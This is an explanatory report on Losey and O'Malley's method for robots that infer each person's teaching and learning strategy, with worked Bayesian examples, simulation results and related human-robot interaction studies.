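# Losey and O'Malley's method for robots that infer how each person teaches and learns

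## Why a robot needs a model of how each person teaches and learns

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that studies machines working beside people. Much of it is about communication. A robot watches a person to find out what they want, or moves in a way that shows the person what it will do. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed a method for robots that do not know in advance how a given person communicates. They introduce the problem with a robot car following a human-driven car. When the human driver slows down, they may be teaching the robot car to slow down as well, or signalling that it should pass.

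To tell from braking whether the driver ahead wants it to slow down or pass, a robot car needs a model of how that driver uses the brakes. In an invented example, one kind of driver brakes mostly as a warning, with probability 0.8 when they want the car behind to slow down and 0.1 when they want it to pass. Another kind brakes mostly to let others by, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 in the same two situations. The robot starts with even odds and sees the driver brake once. It will then conclude that "slow down" is about 89% likely if it assumes the first kind of driver, but only about 22% likely if it assumes the second. If it finds the two kinds equally plausible, it ends up at 56%, so it has learned almost nothing about what the driver wants.

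Losey and O'Malley came to this problem from work on robots that people correct by hand. They published the paper in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in April 2019, when both were at Rice University's Mechatronics and Haptic Interfaces Laboratory, Losey as a doctoral student. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treated a push on a robot's arm as information about how the person wanted the task done, whereas earlier controllers treated it as a disturbance. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) then had the robot track how unsure it was about those wishes. The 2019 paper adds uncertainty about how each person conveys those wishes.

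### Rewards, demonstrations and well-chosen examples

The percentages in the driving example come from Bayes' rule. For each possible answer, multiply the probability it had before by the probability of the new observation if that answer were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The outcome is the robot's belief, a probability distribution over the possible answers. In symbols,

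$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\theta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(u \mid x;\theta')\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta')}$$

where θ is a possible answer, $b(\theta)$ is the probability the robot gives it, $u$ is what the person does, and $x$ is the situation in which they do it. The sum underneath runs over all the possible answers and does the rescaling. The factor $P(u \mid x;\theta)$ is the observation model: the probability the robot gives to each human action, for each possible θ. Everything that the robot assumes about the person sits in that factor.

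Often the robot is trying to learn a reward function, a formula that gives better behaviour a higher score. It is usually a weighted sum, $R = \theta \cdot f$, where $f$ lists measurable features of the behaviour and $\theta$ holds their weights. In the 2018 paper, a robot arm carries coffee across a desk. One feature might record whether the cup passes over a laptop and another whether it passes over a table, and users differ in how much they mind each.

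Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function a person is pursuing from their behaviour. If the user pushes the arm away from the laptop, weights that penalise passing over the laptop become more probable. If the table is next to the laptop, the same push moves the cup away from both, so the robot should stay unsure whether the user cares about the table.

This inference needs some account of how good people are at showing what they want. Nobody guides a many-jointed arm perfectly, so researchers commonly assume a noisily optimal human, one who picks better actions with exponentially higher probability:

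$$P(u \mid x;\theta) \propto \exp\{\alpha\, Q(x,u,\theta)\}$$

$Q$ is the total reward of taking action $u$ now and behaving optimally afterwards, and α sets how close to optimally the person acts. When α is 1, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one action over another if its $Q$ is one unit higher, and about 7.4 times as likely if it is two units higher. The person's choices approach random as α falls towards zero and approach optimal as it grows without limit. Bajcsy and colleagues call this person "noisy-rational" and took the formula from maximum-entropy methods and from models of human behaviour in cognitive science.

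A robot can also be the teacher. Machine teaching studies how a teacher who already knows the answer should choose examples for a learner who does not. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous car whose passengers need to learn how it trades safety against speed. They learn very little from watching it change into an empty lane, since a cautious car and an aggressive one would do much the same. Seeing it speed up and cut in ahead of another car is much more informative. How much the passengers learn depends on how they reason about what they see, so the teacher needs a model of the learner, just as the robot car needed a model of the driver.

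### The two problems

Losey and O'Malley use the same notation for both directions. The target model θ is whatever the teacher wants the learner to know, such as a set of reward weights, a goal, or the length at which a screw stops counting as short. Only the teacher knows the true model, θ*.

When the human is the teacher, their teaching strategy φ determines how their actions depend on what they want to convey. Formally it fixes a probability for every action,

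$$\pi(u \mid x, \theta, \phi)$$

and a robot that knew the person's true strategy φ* could use this expression directly as its observation model. In the driving example the two kinds of driver are two values of φ, and "slow down" and "pass" are two values of θ.

When the robot is the teacher, what matters is the person's learning strategy ψ, which is how they interpret the robot's actions $a$:

$$\pi(a \mid x, \theta, \psi)$$

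The two expressions look alike, but the second is the probability the person assigns to the robot taking action $a$ if its target were θ. The robot may choose its actions by a different rule. For example, a passenger who believes that a car brakes only for danger will infer danger when it brakes, even if it braked for another reason.

Losey and O'Malley call a person's teaching and learning strategies together an interaction strategy, and they state two problems. In *learning with strategy uncertainty*, the robot has a set of possible target models and a set of possible teaching strategies, and it must form the best estimate of θ* from the history of situations and human actions. In *teaching with strategy uncertainty*, the robot knows θ* but has only a set of possible learning strategies, and at each step it must choose the action that best teaches θ*, given the interaction so far. In both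 problems, the robot infers the person's strategy (φ or ψ) in order to learn or teach θ correctly, because otherwise it will misread the person or the person will misread it.

### One strategy for everyone

Before 2019, work on inverse reinforcement learning generally built a single φ into the robot, which assumed that a teacher demonstrates the best behaviour and that any departure from it is noise. This is reasonable if people's departures are haphazard, because they tend to cancel out over many actions, but a consistent habit does not cancel out. If a robot car that assumes the first kind of driver is behind a driver of the second kind, who wants it to pass, each touch of the brakes multiplies the robot's odds in favour of "slow down" by eight (0.8 against 0.1). Two touches take it from even odds to 64 to 1 for the wrong reading, and further evidence makes it more certain of that reading.

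Losey and O'Malley's own 2018 method assumed a fixed strategy of this sort, in which the person intends the best possible correction and misses it by a random error centred on zero, though they also ran simulations with biased feedback. One partial exception was the 2017 work of Nikolaidis and colleagues, which the 2019 paper builds on. Their robot learned how adaptable each user was along with that user's reward function.

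On the teaching side, the study closest to Losey and O'Malley's is by Huang and colleagues, who considered several models of the learner. They wanted people to learn the driving style of a simulated car, and an algorithm picked the most informative examples from 21,216 highway situations. Which examples are most informative depends on how the viewer is assumed to reason. A viewer who reasons exactly would discard every set of weights for which the observed manoeuvre was not the best one, and one example was enough for such a viewer. Real people cannot judge that finely, so Huang and colleagues modelled five approximate viewers. These differed in how they judged whether the car's path was close to the one they expected (by its reward, physical distance, or general type of manoeuvre) and in whether a poor match ruled out a set of weights or only made it less likely.

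They then tested the resulting lessons on 191 people online, of whom 161 passed an attention check. Each participant saw the examples chosen for one type of viewer and then, in six new situations, tried to pick the car's path from four options. The lesson for a viewer who judges by physical distance and rules out poor matches worked best, and it significantly beat the lesson for the exact reasoner (p = 0.025). Lessons for most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact reasoner's. The best lesson did not significantly beat a set of randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23) until the researchers also required the examples to cover every type of manoeuvre (p = 0.049). They added that requirement because people who had only seen the car merge in front of others tended to think it always merged in front, which none of the models had predicted.

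A better model of the learner can therefore improve teaching, but a model that looks plausible is not necessarily better. The study could not show whether the same model suits everyone. Each participant saw only one lesson, and the analysis compared group averages, so some participants might have learned more from a lesson that did worse overall. Losey and O'Malley address this problem. Like Huang and colleagues, they consider several learning strategies, but their robot tries to infer from each person's responses which one that person uses.

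The single-strategy assumption is still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models the human as noisily optimal, with one number for how rational the person is. A similar assumption appears in the training of language models, where people compare pairs of answers and a program infers a reward function from their choices. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the standard model in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In that model, the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. The formula has no term for who is comparing them, although the same survey describes human feedback as heterogeneous across annotators. In robotics, *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, a research agenda by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues in a March 2026 journal issue, calls variation in teaching a "critical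 roadblock" to using learning robots outside the laboratory. It says that current algorithms often treat teachers as static and reliable, although real teachers vary, change their approach, and get tired or frustrated.

### How people say they would teach

This matters only if people teach in different ways. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens studied this in *Teaching is a Process* (August 2026), with as few constraints on the teacher as possible. Their 34 participants watched videos of two simulated robots learning by trial and error. One was a cleaning robot that had to find patches of dirt on a grid without hitting the furniture, and the other was a robot arm that had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. Each robot appeared in three clips, from early, middle and late in its training. After each clip, the participants wrote in their own words how they would help the robot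 learn better, giving 204 answers in total.

Hilpert and colleagues sorted the answers using a scheme called TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies, and found five strategies. Some people wanted to coach the robot as it worked, with brief remarks such as "move slower". Others wanted to re-engineer the robot, for instance by fitting a clip-like hand to grip the medicine. Others would have changed the task ("i wouldnt have that many vases"). The fourth strategy was to leave the robot alone so that it could learn on its own, and the fifth was to stand back because it already seemed to have mastered the job.

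The participants watched recordings, without being able to intervene, and described what they would do. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design because people who teach a live robot start adapting their signals to its faults, and the researchers wanted to see what people would do before that happens. The study therefore contains no teaching actions, so it can't be used to check whether a formula such as $\pi(u \mid x,\theta,\phi)$ predicts what a teacher does. One investigator did the primary coding of the answers, senior colleagues reviewed the categories, and the researchers call the work exploratory.

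"Strategy" also has a broader meaning in this study than in Losey and O'Malley's paper. Their φ assigns probabilities to actions from a list that the robot's designer has fixed beforehand. The coaches might fit into such a list, but taking away the vases or bolting on a new hand is probably not on it. The study therefore gives decent support to the premise that people teach differently, but much less to the idea that a designer could list the alternatives in advance. The five strategies among the 204 answers also don't show that there are five kinds of person, because each participant answered six times and the mix of strategies shifted as the robots improved. Losey and O'Malley, by contrast, assume that each person keeps to one strategy throughout.

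## Sorting screws for a teacher whose method is unknown

Losey and O'Malley introduce their learning method with a sorting job. From a set of screws of different lengths, a person points to one they count as short, and a robot sorts the others into a short box and a long box without further help. The target model θ is the longest length that still counts as short, and the robot's reward is the number of screws it puts in the right box. The job then repeats with the same person, who points to another screw.

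What the robot can conclude from a screw depends on why the person chose it. Losey and O'Malley give their simulated people two possible teaching strategies. A threshold-pointing teacher tries to show where the boundary lies, so they pick a screw close to it:

$$\pi(u \mid \theta, \phi_1) \propto \exp\{-\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\theta - u|\}$$

Here $u$ is the length of the chosen screw. A screw one unit farther from the threshold is about 0.61 times as likely to be chosen. The paper describes this teacher as noisily indicating the short screw closest to the threshold, but the formula is symmetrical, so a screw one unit above the threshold is as likely as one a unit below it. A random teacher picks any short screw, with occasional mistakes, so each short screw has a weight of 0.9 and each long screw a weight of 0.1. These weights are relative, and the robot must rescale them to sum to one across the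 screws on the table.

### Three observation models

All the robots in the comparison update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. They differ only in their observation model, $P(u \mid x;\theta)$. In the formulas below, the superscript $t$ counts the person's actions.

A fixed-strategy robot picks one strategy, $\phi^0$, and reads everyone through it, so its observation model is simply $\pi(u \mid x,\theta,\phi^0)$.

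The Prior robot averages over the strategies, weighting each by how common it expects it to be:

$$P(u^t \mid x^t;\theta) = \sum_{\phi} \pi(u^t \mid x^t,\theta,\phi)\; b^0(\phi)$$

The weights $b^0(\phi)$ stay the same however much the robot sees of a person. (Losey and O'Malley write integrals, which also cover the continuous strategies of their gridworld simulation. For a short list of strategies they reduce to sums.)

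The Joint robot holds a belief over pairs, each made up of a threshold and a strategy, and updates all the pairs together:

$$b^{t+1}(\theta,\phi) \propto b^t(\theta,\phi)\; \pi(u^t \mid x^t,\theta,\phi)$$

To compare this robot with the others, split the joint belief into two factors, $b^t(\theta,\phi) = b^t(\theta)\,b^t(\phi \mid \theta)$, and add up over the strategies. The result has the same form as the ordinary Bayesian update for θ, with the observation model

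$$P(u^t \mid x^t;\theta) = \sum_{\phi} \pi(u^t \mid x^t,\theta,\phi)\; b^t(\phi \mid \theta)$$

The new factor, $b^t(\phi \mid \theta)$, is the probability of each strategy if the threshold is θ, given what the person has done so far. If the robot keeps this factor at its starting value, $b^0(\phi)$, the formula becomes the Prior robot's. If the robot also puts all of that starting probability on one strategy, the formula becomes the fixed-strategy robot's. Both robots are therefore special cases of the Joint robot.

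Losey and O'Malley call the joint update an optimal learning rule. It is optimal when the robot's list includes the person's real strategy, the starting probabilities are right, and the person's choices are independent of one another given the threshold and the strategy. The Prior robot would also be optimal for a person who drew a new strategy at random before every action. It goes wrong with ordinary users because it ignores the evidence in their earlier choices about how they teach.

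### Three screws from a random teacher

An example made up for this report shows the difference. There are ten screws, with lengths from 1 to 10. The threshold is either 4 or 8, the teacher is either threshold-pointing or random, and the robot starts by treating all four combinations as equally likely. The threshold is actually 8 and the teacher is random. The teacher points to screws 4, 1, and 7, in that order.

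The table gives the probability of each choice under each pair, rescaled so that the probabilities for the ten screws add up to 1. For instance, with a threshold of 8, the random teacher's weights add up to 8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 7.4, so each short screw has a probability of 0.9 / 7.4, or about 0.122.

| Threshold and teacher | Screw 4 | Screw 1 | Screw 7 | Product × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, threshold-pointing | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.175 | 0.059 |
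| 8, random | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 1.799 |
| 4, threshold-pointing | 0.273 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 1.014 |
| 4, random | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.024 | 1.093 |

A robot that assumes threshold-pointing uses only the two threshold-pointing rows. It gives the true threshold a probability of 0.059 / (0.059 + 1.014), or 5.5%. The ideal robot knows that this teacher is random, so it compares 1.799 with 1.093 and gives the true threshold 62%. It is still not very sure, because screws 4 and 1 are short under either threshold. They slightly favour a threshold of 4, because a random teacher is more likely to pick any given short screw when there are fewer of them.

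The Joint robot uses all four rows. It adds the two products for a threshold of 8 and divides by the total, which gives 1.858 / 3.965, or 47%.

The Prior robot has to average the probabilities across strategies at each step before multiplying them. For a threshold of 8, the averages are 0.080, 0.065 and 0.148, and their product is 0.00078. For a threshold of 4, the averages are 0.244, 0.138 and 0.042, and their product is 0.00142. The robot therefore gives the true threshold, 8, a probability of 35%.

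The Prior and Joint robots' estimates of the threshold first differ at the second screw. After the first, both give a threshold of 8 a probability of 25%. But the Joint robot has also inferred that, if the threshold were 8, a teacher who pointed to screw 4 would probably be choosing at random (76%). Such a teacher could easily point to screw 1 next, so the Joint robot treats screw 1 as weaker evidence for a threshold of 4, with a factor of only 1.4. The Prior robot still assigns threshold-pointing its original probability, so its factor is 2.1.

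These probabilities matter only because they determine how each robot sorts screws 5 to 8, the ones in dispute. To get as many screws as possible into the right box, a robot sorts them by whichever threshold it finds more probable. After three screws, only the ideal robot sorts these four correctly. The Joint robot gives the correct threshold a probability of 47%, so it missorts all four, as do the other two robots. If the teacher then points to screw 6, the Joint robot's probability rises to 64% and it sorts them correctly, while the Prior robot's is almost exactly 50% and the threshold-pointing robot's is still 6%.

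Averaged over the random teacher's choices, each further screw multiplies the threshold-pointing robot's odds in favour of the wrong threshold by about 1.9, so more screws would not help it. The Prior robot's odds on the right threshold grow by only about 5% a screw, compared with about 65% for the ideal robot. The Joint robot's odds eventually grow by about 20% a screw. It is slower than the ideal robot because it must also rule out the possibility that the threshold is 4 and a threshold-pointing teacher is aiming poorly.

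### The simulation with 100,000 teachers

Losey and O'Malley averaged their results over 100,000 simulated users, each with a constant threshold and strategy. At every step, the robot saw one choice, updated its belief and sorted ten screws. The comparison included five robots: one that assumed threshold-pointing, one that assumed random choice, Prior, Joint and the ideal robot.

When half the users followed each strategy and the robots were given this split, Prior made fewer errors than either fixed-strategy robot. Joint matched Prior after one screw because it had not yet learned anything about the teacher, but it made fewer errors than Prior over further screws. Losey and O'Malley also ran a version in which 70% of users were threshold-pointers and report the same advantage for Joint.

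In the hardest version for the method, 90% of users were threshold-pointers, but Prior and Joint began with even odds on the two strategies. Prior did worse than a robot that assumed everyone was a threshold-pointer. That robot was wrong about one user in ten, whereas Prior gave too little weight to the evidence from the other nine at every step. Joint corrected its odds separately for each user, and its sorting converged to that of the ideal robot.

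So a designer who lists the right strategies doesn't need to know how common each one is, provided that the robot sees several actions from each person. This is useful because a designer will rarely have such figures for a new group of users. The result applies less to a robot that sees only one or two actions, because Joint has no advantage over Prior after the first action and needs time to correct a bad prior. The simulation also didn't test other strategies, since every simulated user chose screws by one of the two formulas that the robot already had.

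### People who change how they teach

Losey and O'Malley assume that each person's strategy is constant and that nothing the robot does affects it. They note that earlier research made the same assumption. They add in one sentence that the method could handle changing strategies with a forgetting factor or a transition model, but their simulations include neither.

A forgetting factor gives older evidence less weight, so that the robot's idea of the person can change. It would have to apply mainly to the strategy, because a robot that also forgot the threshold would lose what it was there to learn. A transition model adds a step between actions:

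$$\tilde{b}^{\,t}(\theta,\phi) = \sum_{\phi'} T(\phi \mid \phi')\; b^t(\theta,\phi')$$

where $T(\phi \mid \phi')$ is the probability that someone who was using strategy $\phi'$ has switched to $\phi$. Suppose that before each action the person keeps their strategy with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise draws a new one from the prior. With ε at zero, this is the Joint robot. With ε at one, it is the Prior robot. The more often people switch, the less there is to gain from learning how they taught a moment ago.

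*How Do Humans Teach*, by Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, provides some evidence on how people teach a threshold. The researchers asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The participants first laid out photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled each one. They then held up cards for the robot one at a time, using as few as they thought necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze but learned nothing and gave no other response.

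None of the 31 participants began near their own boundary, where a teacher who points out the threshold would begin. Twenty started with the most graspable object and six with the least graspable, and most participants said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. Using a simple rule, the researchers classified 14 people as starting at the extremes and working inwards, 14 as moving along the line from one end towards the other, and three as showing only graspable objects.

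People who work inwards from the extremes follow one plan throughout, but each card they choose depends on the cards they have already shown, which breaks the independence that the Joint robot's update relies on. In the screw task, such a person would look like a random teacher at first and a threshold-pointer by the end. A designer could handle this by adding the plan to the list and treating the screws already shown as part of the situation $x$. But neither of the two strategies in the simulation resembles what most of these people did, although the tasks differ in that Khan and colleagues' teachers could show examples from both sides of the boundary.

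### People who respond to the robot

The robot in that study barely reacted to its teachers, but people adjust to a robot that does react. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (2014), Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues had 59 people with almost no experience of robots demonstrate eight everyday actions, such as cleaning a window with a sponge or hanging up a telephone. After each demonstration the robot either copied the path of the movement or went straight to its end point, and the person could then demonstrate again. The robot's gaze also varied, following the action, wandering at random or staying still. Vollmer and colleagues concluded that this feedback strongly shaped how people demonstrated what mattered in an action.

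The robot's responses followed preset rules, so people were adapting to learning that was not happening. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, found the same pattern in other studies of robots that did not learn. Teachers changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing. Their preliminary review covers 20 papers, all taken from the reference list of Baraka and colleagues' research agenda.

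The most detailed figures come from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole, and pushed the arm whenever they thought it needed correcting. The arm was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts for half of them and in 25% for the other half. The researchers also varied whether the arm's path was direct, exaggerated so that an onlooker could tell early where it was going (legible motion), or misleading.

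People supervising the robots did not correct 11.3% of the poor robot's impending failures, compared with 2.8% of the good robot's. They unnecessarily corrected 9.8% of the good robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's. When the motion was legible, they also stepped in earlier with the good robot, after an average of 13.6 seconds instead of 14.8. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting people to trust a good robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

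Legible motion had no significant effect on how often people misjudged whether the robot needed help. More forceful corrections tended to be more precise in every condition, but for the poor robot this link was significantly weaker with legible motion than with direct motion (p = 0.0075).

Each of the six conditions had ten participants, and each participant saw only one kind of robot. The comparison therefore shows that people treat good and poor robots differently on average, but not that one person changes as a robot improves. Participants did miss more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which hints at change over time.

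The method is meant to make the robot better at its job, but as the robot improves, the same push, or the absence of a push, may come to mean something different. The screw task has a similar problem. The robot sorts ten screws in front of its teacher at every step, but the simulated teacher picks the next screw as if they had not seen the result. A real teacher who saw screws 5 to 8 in the wrong box would probably point to one of them. That response would be very informative to a robot that expected it, but the Joint robot has no way to represent it. A plain transition model would not help much, because the probability of switching would have to depend on what the robot had just done.

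### Estimating the strategy again at each interaction

Losey's later work builds in that dependence. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, divide a long collaboration into separate interactions, such as rounds of a game. The person keeps one strategy $z$ within an interaction and may change it before the next:

$$z^{i+1} = f_p(z^i, \tau^i)$$

Here $\tau^i$ is what the robot experienced in interaction $i$, including its own actions, so the person's next strategy can depend on the robot's behaviour. The function $f_p$ describes how a particular person reacts, and it can also change.

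One neural network compresses the robot's record of an interaction into a few numbers that stand for $z$, so the designer doesn't write a list of strategies. The network is trained so that these numbers can be used to predict the robot's rewards. A second network uses the last several values of $z$ to estimate how this person reacts. The robot uses both estimates to predict the person's next strategy and chooses its actions accordingly. Losey summarises the approach in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, saying that the robot revises its estimate at each new interaction using what happened in the previous one.

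In this work a strategy is any pattern of behaviour, such as where a player will hide, and the robot tries to earn reward rather than learn a threshold or other target model from a teacher. The work therefore does not test the 2019 method with changing teachers, but it does show that a robot can track real people whose behaviour changes. In a computer game of tag, 22 people hid at points around a circle while the robot tried to reach them, over 15,000 rounds in total. The new method caught them 37% more often than an earlier one that assumed everybody reacts in the same way. It also nudged people towards hiding places that were easier for the robot to reach, whereas the 2019 paper had assumed that a robot could not influence a person's strategy.

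Some of the variety among the players came from a rule that limited how far they could move in one round. Parekh and Losey added it because everyone in early trials fled to the opposite side of the circle.

Losey and O'Malley also tested their method on a robot arm that had to pick the same coloured block as a person, after 10,000 practice rounds with simulated partners. The 11 participants were told to keep to one pattern throughout. Within 30 rounds each, the robot matched people significantly more often with the new method than with the earlier one, and it did better with 10 of the participants. The exception was a man who, apparently by accident, used a pattern from the robot's practice rounds with the earlier method and a pattern new to the robot with the new method.

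## Showing a person the robot's goal without knowing how they learn

In the second half of Losey and O'Malley's paper, the robot teaches and the person learns. A robot arm is reaching for a plate near a cup, and a person watching needs to know which of the two it is reaching for. The target model θ is now the robot's goal, and θ* is the plate. At each step, the person sees part of the arm's movement and updates their guess about where it is heading.

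The arm can move straight towards the plate, or it can swing wide of the cup so that it looks less likely to be heading there. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled this distinction mathematically. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, whereas legible motion reveals the goal early. Their experiments confirmed that the two can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating the motion made it significantly more legible up to a point, beyond which it confused people and made them significantly less confident about the goal.

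Those findings describe people on average. Losey and O'Malley instead suppose that there are two kinds of people, those who learn best from legible motion and those who learn best from predictable motion. They offer this as an illustration, with probabilities they chose themselves, and cite no evidence that real observers divide this way.

### Predicting what the person will conclude

The robot models the person as a Bayesian learner. If the person's belief before the movement is $b^t(\theta)$, their belief afterwards is

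$$b^{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{b^t(\theta)\;\pi(a^t \mid x^t;\theta,\psi^*)}{Z(\psi^*)}, \qquad Z(\psi) = \sum_{\xi} b^t(\xi)\;\pi(a^t \mid x^t;\xi,\psi)$$

Here $a^t$ is the robot's movement and $Z$ does the rescaling. As before, π stands for what the person expects the robot to do.

A robot that knew ψ* could work out the person's next belief for every movement available to it and pick the movement that leaves them most confident in the true goal:

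$$a^t = \arg\max_a\; b^{t+1}(\theta^*)$$

This rule is greedy, meaning that it looks only one step ahead. A robot that doesn't know ψ* makes a separate prediction for each strategy and averages them:

$$\hat b^{\,t+1}(\theta) = \sum_{\psi} \frac{u^t(\theta)\;\pi(a^t \mid x^t;\theta,\psi)}{Z(\psi)}\; b^t(\psi)$$

The person's response is $u^t(\theta)$, which the paper assumes is their entire current belief, so $u^t = b^t$. The weight $b^t(\psi)$ is the probability the robot gives to each learning strategy. Only the Learn robot revises these weights as the person responds.

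The Prior robot averages slightly differently here than in the screw task. It rescales within each strategy before averaging, because each possible person would revise their belief in their own way. In the screw task, it averaged the probabilities of an action before rescaling, because it was revising its own belief.

### Choosing a movement

The paper gives the probabilities each kind of person assigns to three movements towards the robot's true goal: direct, slightly exaggerated and fully exaggerated. For a legible-motion learner they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45, a total of 0.85. For a predictable-motion learner they are 0.35, 0.2 and 0.15, a total of 0.70. If the three movements towards the other goal share the remaining probability equally, each has a probability of 0.05 for the legible-motion learner and 0.10 for the predictable-motion learner.

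In this example, the person starts out thinking that the cup and the plate are equally likely goals. The arm then makes a slightly exaggerated movement towards the plate. A legible-motion learner gives that movement a probability of 0.3 if the goal is the plate and 0.05 if it is the cup, and so becomes 0.3 / 0.35, or 86%, confident in the plate. The other results are calculated in the same way.

| Movement towards the plate | Legible-motion learner's confidence | Predictable-motion learner's confidence | Average, half of each | Average, 80% legible-motion learners |
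|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 67% | 78% | 72% | 69% |
| Slightly exaggerated | 86% | 67% | 76% | 82% |
| Fully exaggerated | 90% | 60% | 75% | 84% |

If people are split evenly between the two kinds of learner, slight exaggeration works best overall, although it is not the best movement for either kind. If 80% are legible-motion learners, full exaggeration works best. Losey and O'Malley report the same choices. With these numbers, the robot should exaggerate slightly when it puts the probability of a legible-motion learner between about 37% and 61%, move directly when the probability is lower, and exaggerate fully when it is higher.

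If people expected a robot heading for the cup to make the three movements towards the plate in the ratio 3:2:1, from direct to fully exaggerated, rather than equally often, full exaggeration would teach both groups best. That would contradict the paper's description of the second group, so something close to an equal split seems likely.

### Working out how the person learns

The person's response also tells the robot how they learn. After a slightly exaggerated movement, a legible-motion learner should report 86% confidence in the plate and a predictable-motion learner 67%. The Learn robot compares the report with both predictions:

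$$b^t(\psi) \propto b^{t-1}(\psi)\; P\!\left[\,u^t \;\middle|\; \frac{u^{t-1}\,\pi(a^{t-1}\mid x^{t-1};\theta,\psi)}{Z(\psi)}\right]$$

The fraction is the belief that a person with strategy ψ would now hold. The closer the report is to this belief, the more probable that strategy becomes. Losey and O'Malley measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and note that other measures would also work.

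The more strongly the robot penalises a mismatch, the sooner it becomes confident about how the person learns. If it trusted reports completely, one report of 86% would be enough to make it certain. If the likelihood were $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the divergence, the same report would raise the probability of a legible-motion learner only from 50% to 52%. Losey and O'Malley describe the Learn robot as shifting gradually towards one kind of movement, so their version evidently allowed for some error.

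The early reports are the most useful for inferring how a person learns. Once a person is 98% sure the robot's goal is the plate, another slightly exaggerated movement would raise that to 99.7% or 99.0%, depending on how they learn, and few people could reliably report such a small difference.

### Results with 100,000 simulated users

Losey and O'Malley averaged their results over 100,000 simulated people. The robot could choose from six movements, three for each goal. When the two kinds of people were equally common, the Prior and Learn robots taught better than either fixed-strategy robot after a single movement. Over further movements, the Prior robot kept compromising between the two kinds of people, while the Learn robot adapted to the person.

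Losey and O'Malley also tested a group in which 70% were predictable-motion learners, while the robot initially treated both learning strategies as equally likely. The Learn robot eventually taught better than even the robot that always assumed the more common strategy. In every test where its prior was wrong, the Learn robot taught as well as the ideal robot after about five steps.

That last figure is less informative than it seems, because the robot has little left to teach after five steps. The following table continues the worked example with people split evenly between the two kinds. The Learn row is a best case, in which the robot identifies the person's strategy from their first report.

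| Robot | After 1 movement | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fully exaggerated | 75% | 84% | 94% |
| Always direct | 72% | 86% | 98% |
| Prior (always slightly exaggerated) | 76% | 89% | 98.5% |
| Learn, at best | 76% | 93% | 99.8% |
| Ideal | 84% | 96% | 99.9% |

Learning the person's strategy helps the robot most at the second and third movements. By the fifth, the Prior robot is also within two percentage points of the ideal. The Learn robot would gain more if it showed the same person a series of goals, since it could start each new goal already knowing how they learn.

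### Moving in order to find out how someone learns

The Learn robot described so far picks up information about the person as a by-product of teaching. Losey and O'Malley also describe active teaching, in which the robot chooses some movements partly to learn from the person's response. In its full form, active teaching is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is ψ*, and the reward at each step is the person's confidence in the true goal. An exact solution would balance learning more about the person against using what the robot already knows, over all the remaining steps.

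Since exact solutions are often too expensive to compute, the paper offers a shortcut:

$$a^t = \arg\max_a \left\{ b^{t+1}(\theta^*) - \lambda\, H\big(b^{t+1}(\psi)\big) \right\}$$

$H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the robot is sure of the person's strategy and highest when all the strategies are equally likely. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much confidence in the goal the robot will give up to learn about the person. When λ is zero, the rule is the same as the greedy rule.

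In the cup-and-plate example, the two kinds of people would report confidence levels 11 percentage points apart after a direct movement, 19 apart after a slightly exaggerated one and 30 apart after a fully exaggerated one. Average confidence is only about one point lower after full exaggeration than after slight exaggeration, so even a modest λ could make full exaggeration the better first move. This would be worse for the predictable-motion learners, who would be 60% sure of the plate after the first movement when they could have been 67% sure. The paper reports no test of active teaching, in simulation or with people.

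### Real people do not report their whole belief

The strongest assumption in this half of the paper is that $u^t = b^t$, meaning that the person's response tells the robot exactly what they believe. The robot starts its next prediction from this reported belief and uses it as its only evidence about how the person learns. Losey and O'Malley call this assumption the simplest case and suggest that a response could instead be a test answer or an attempt at the task.

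A test answer contains much less information. Suppose the robot asks the person which object it is reaching for. After a slightly exaggerated movement, both kinds of learner think the plate is more likely. If they always name the likelier object, both say "plate" and the robot learns nothing about their strategies. If they name each object with the probability they assign to it, the answer "plate" raises the probability that the person is a legible-motion learner from 50% to 56%. The robot also no longer knows exactly what the person believes, so it has to keep a probability distribution over their beliefs as well as their strategies.

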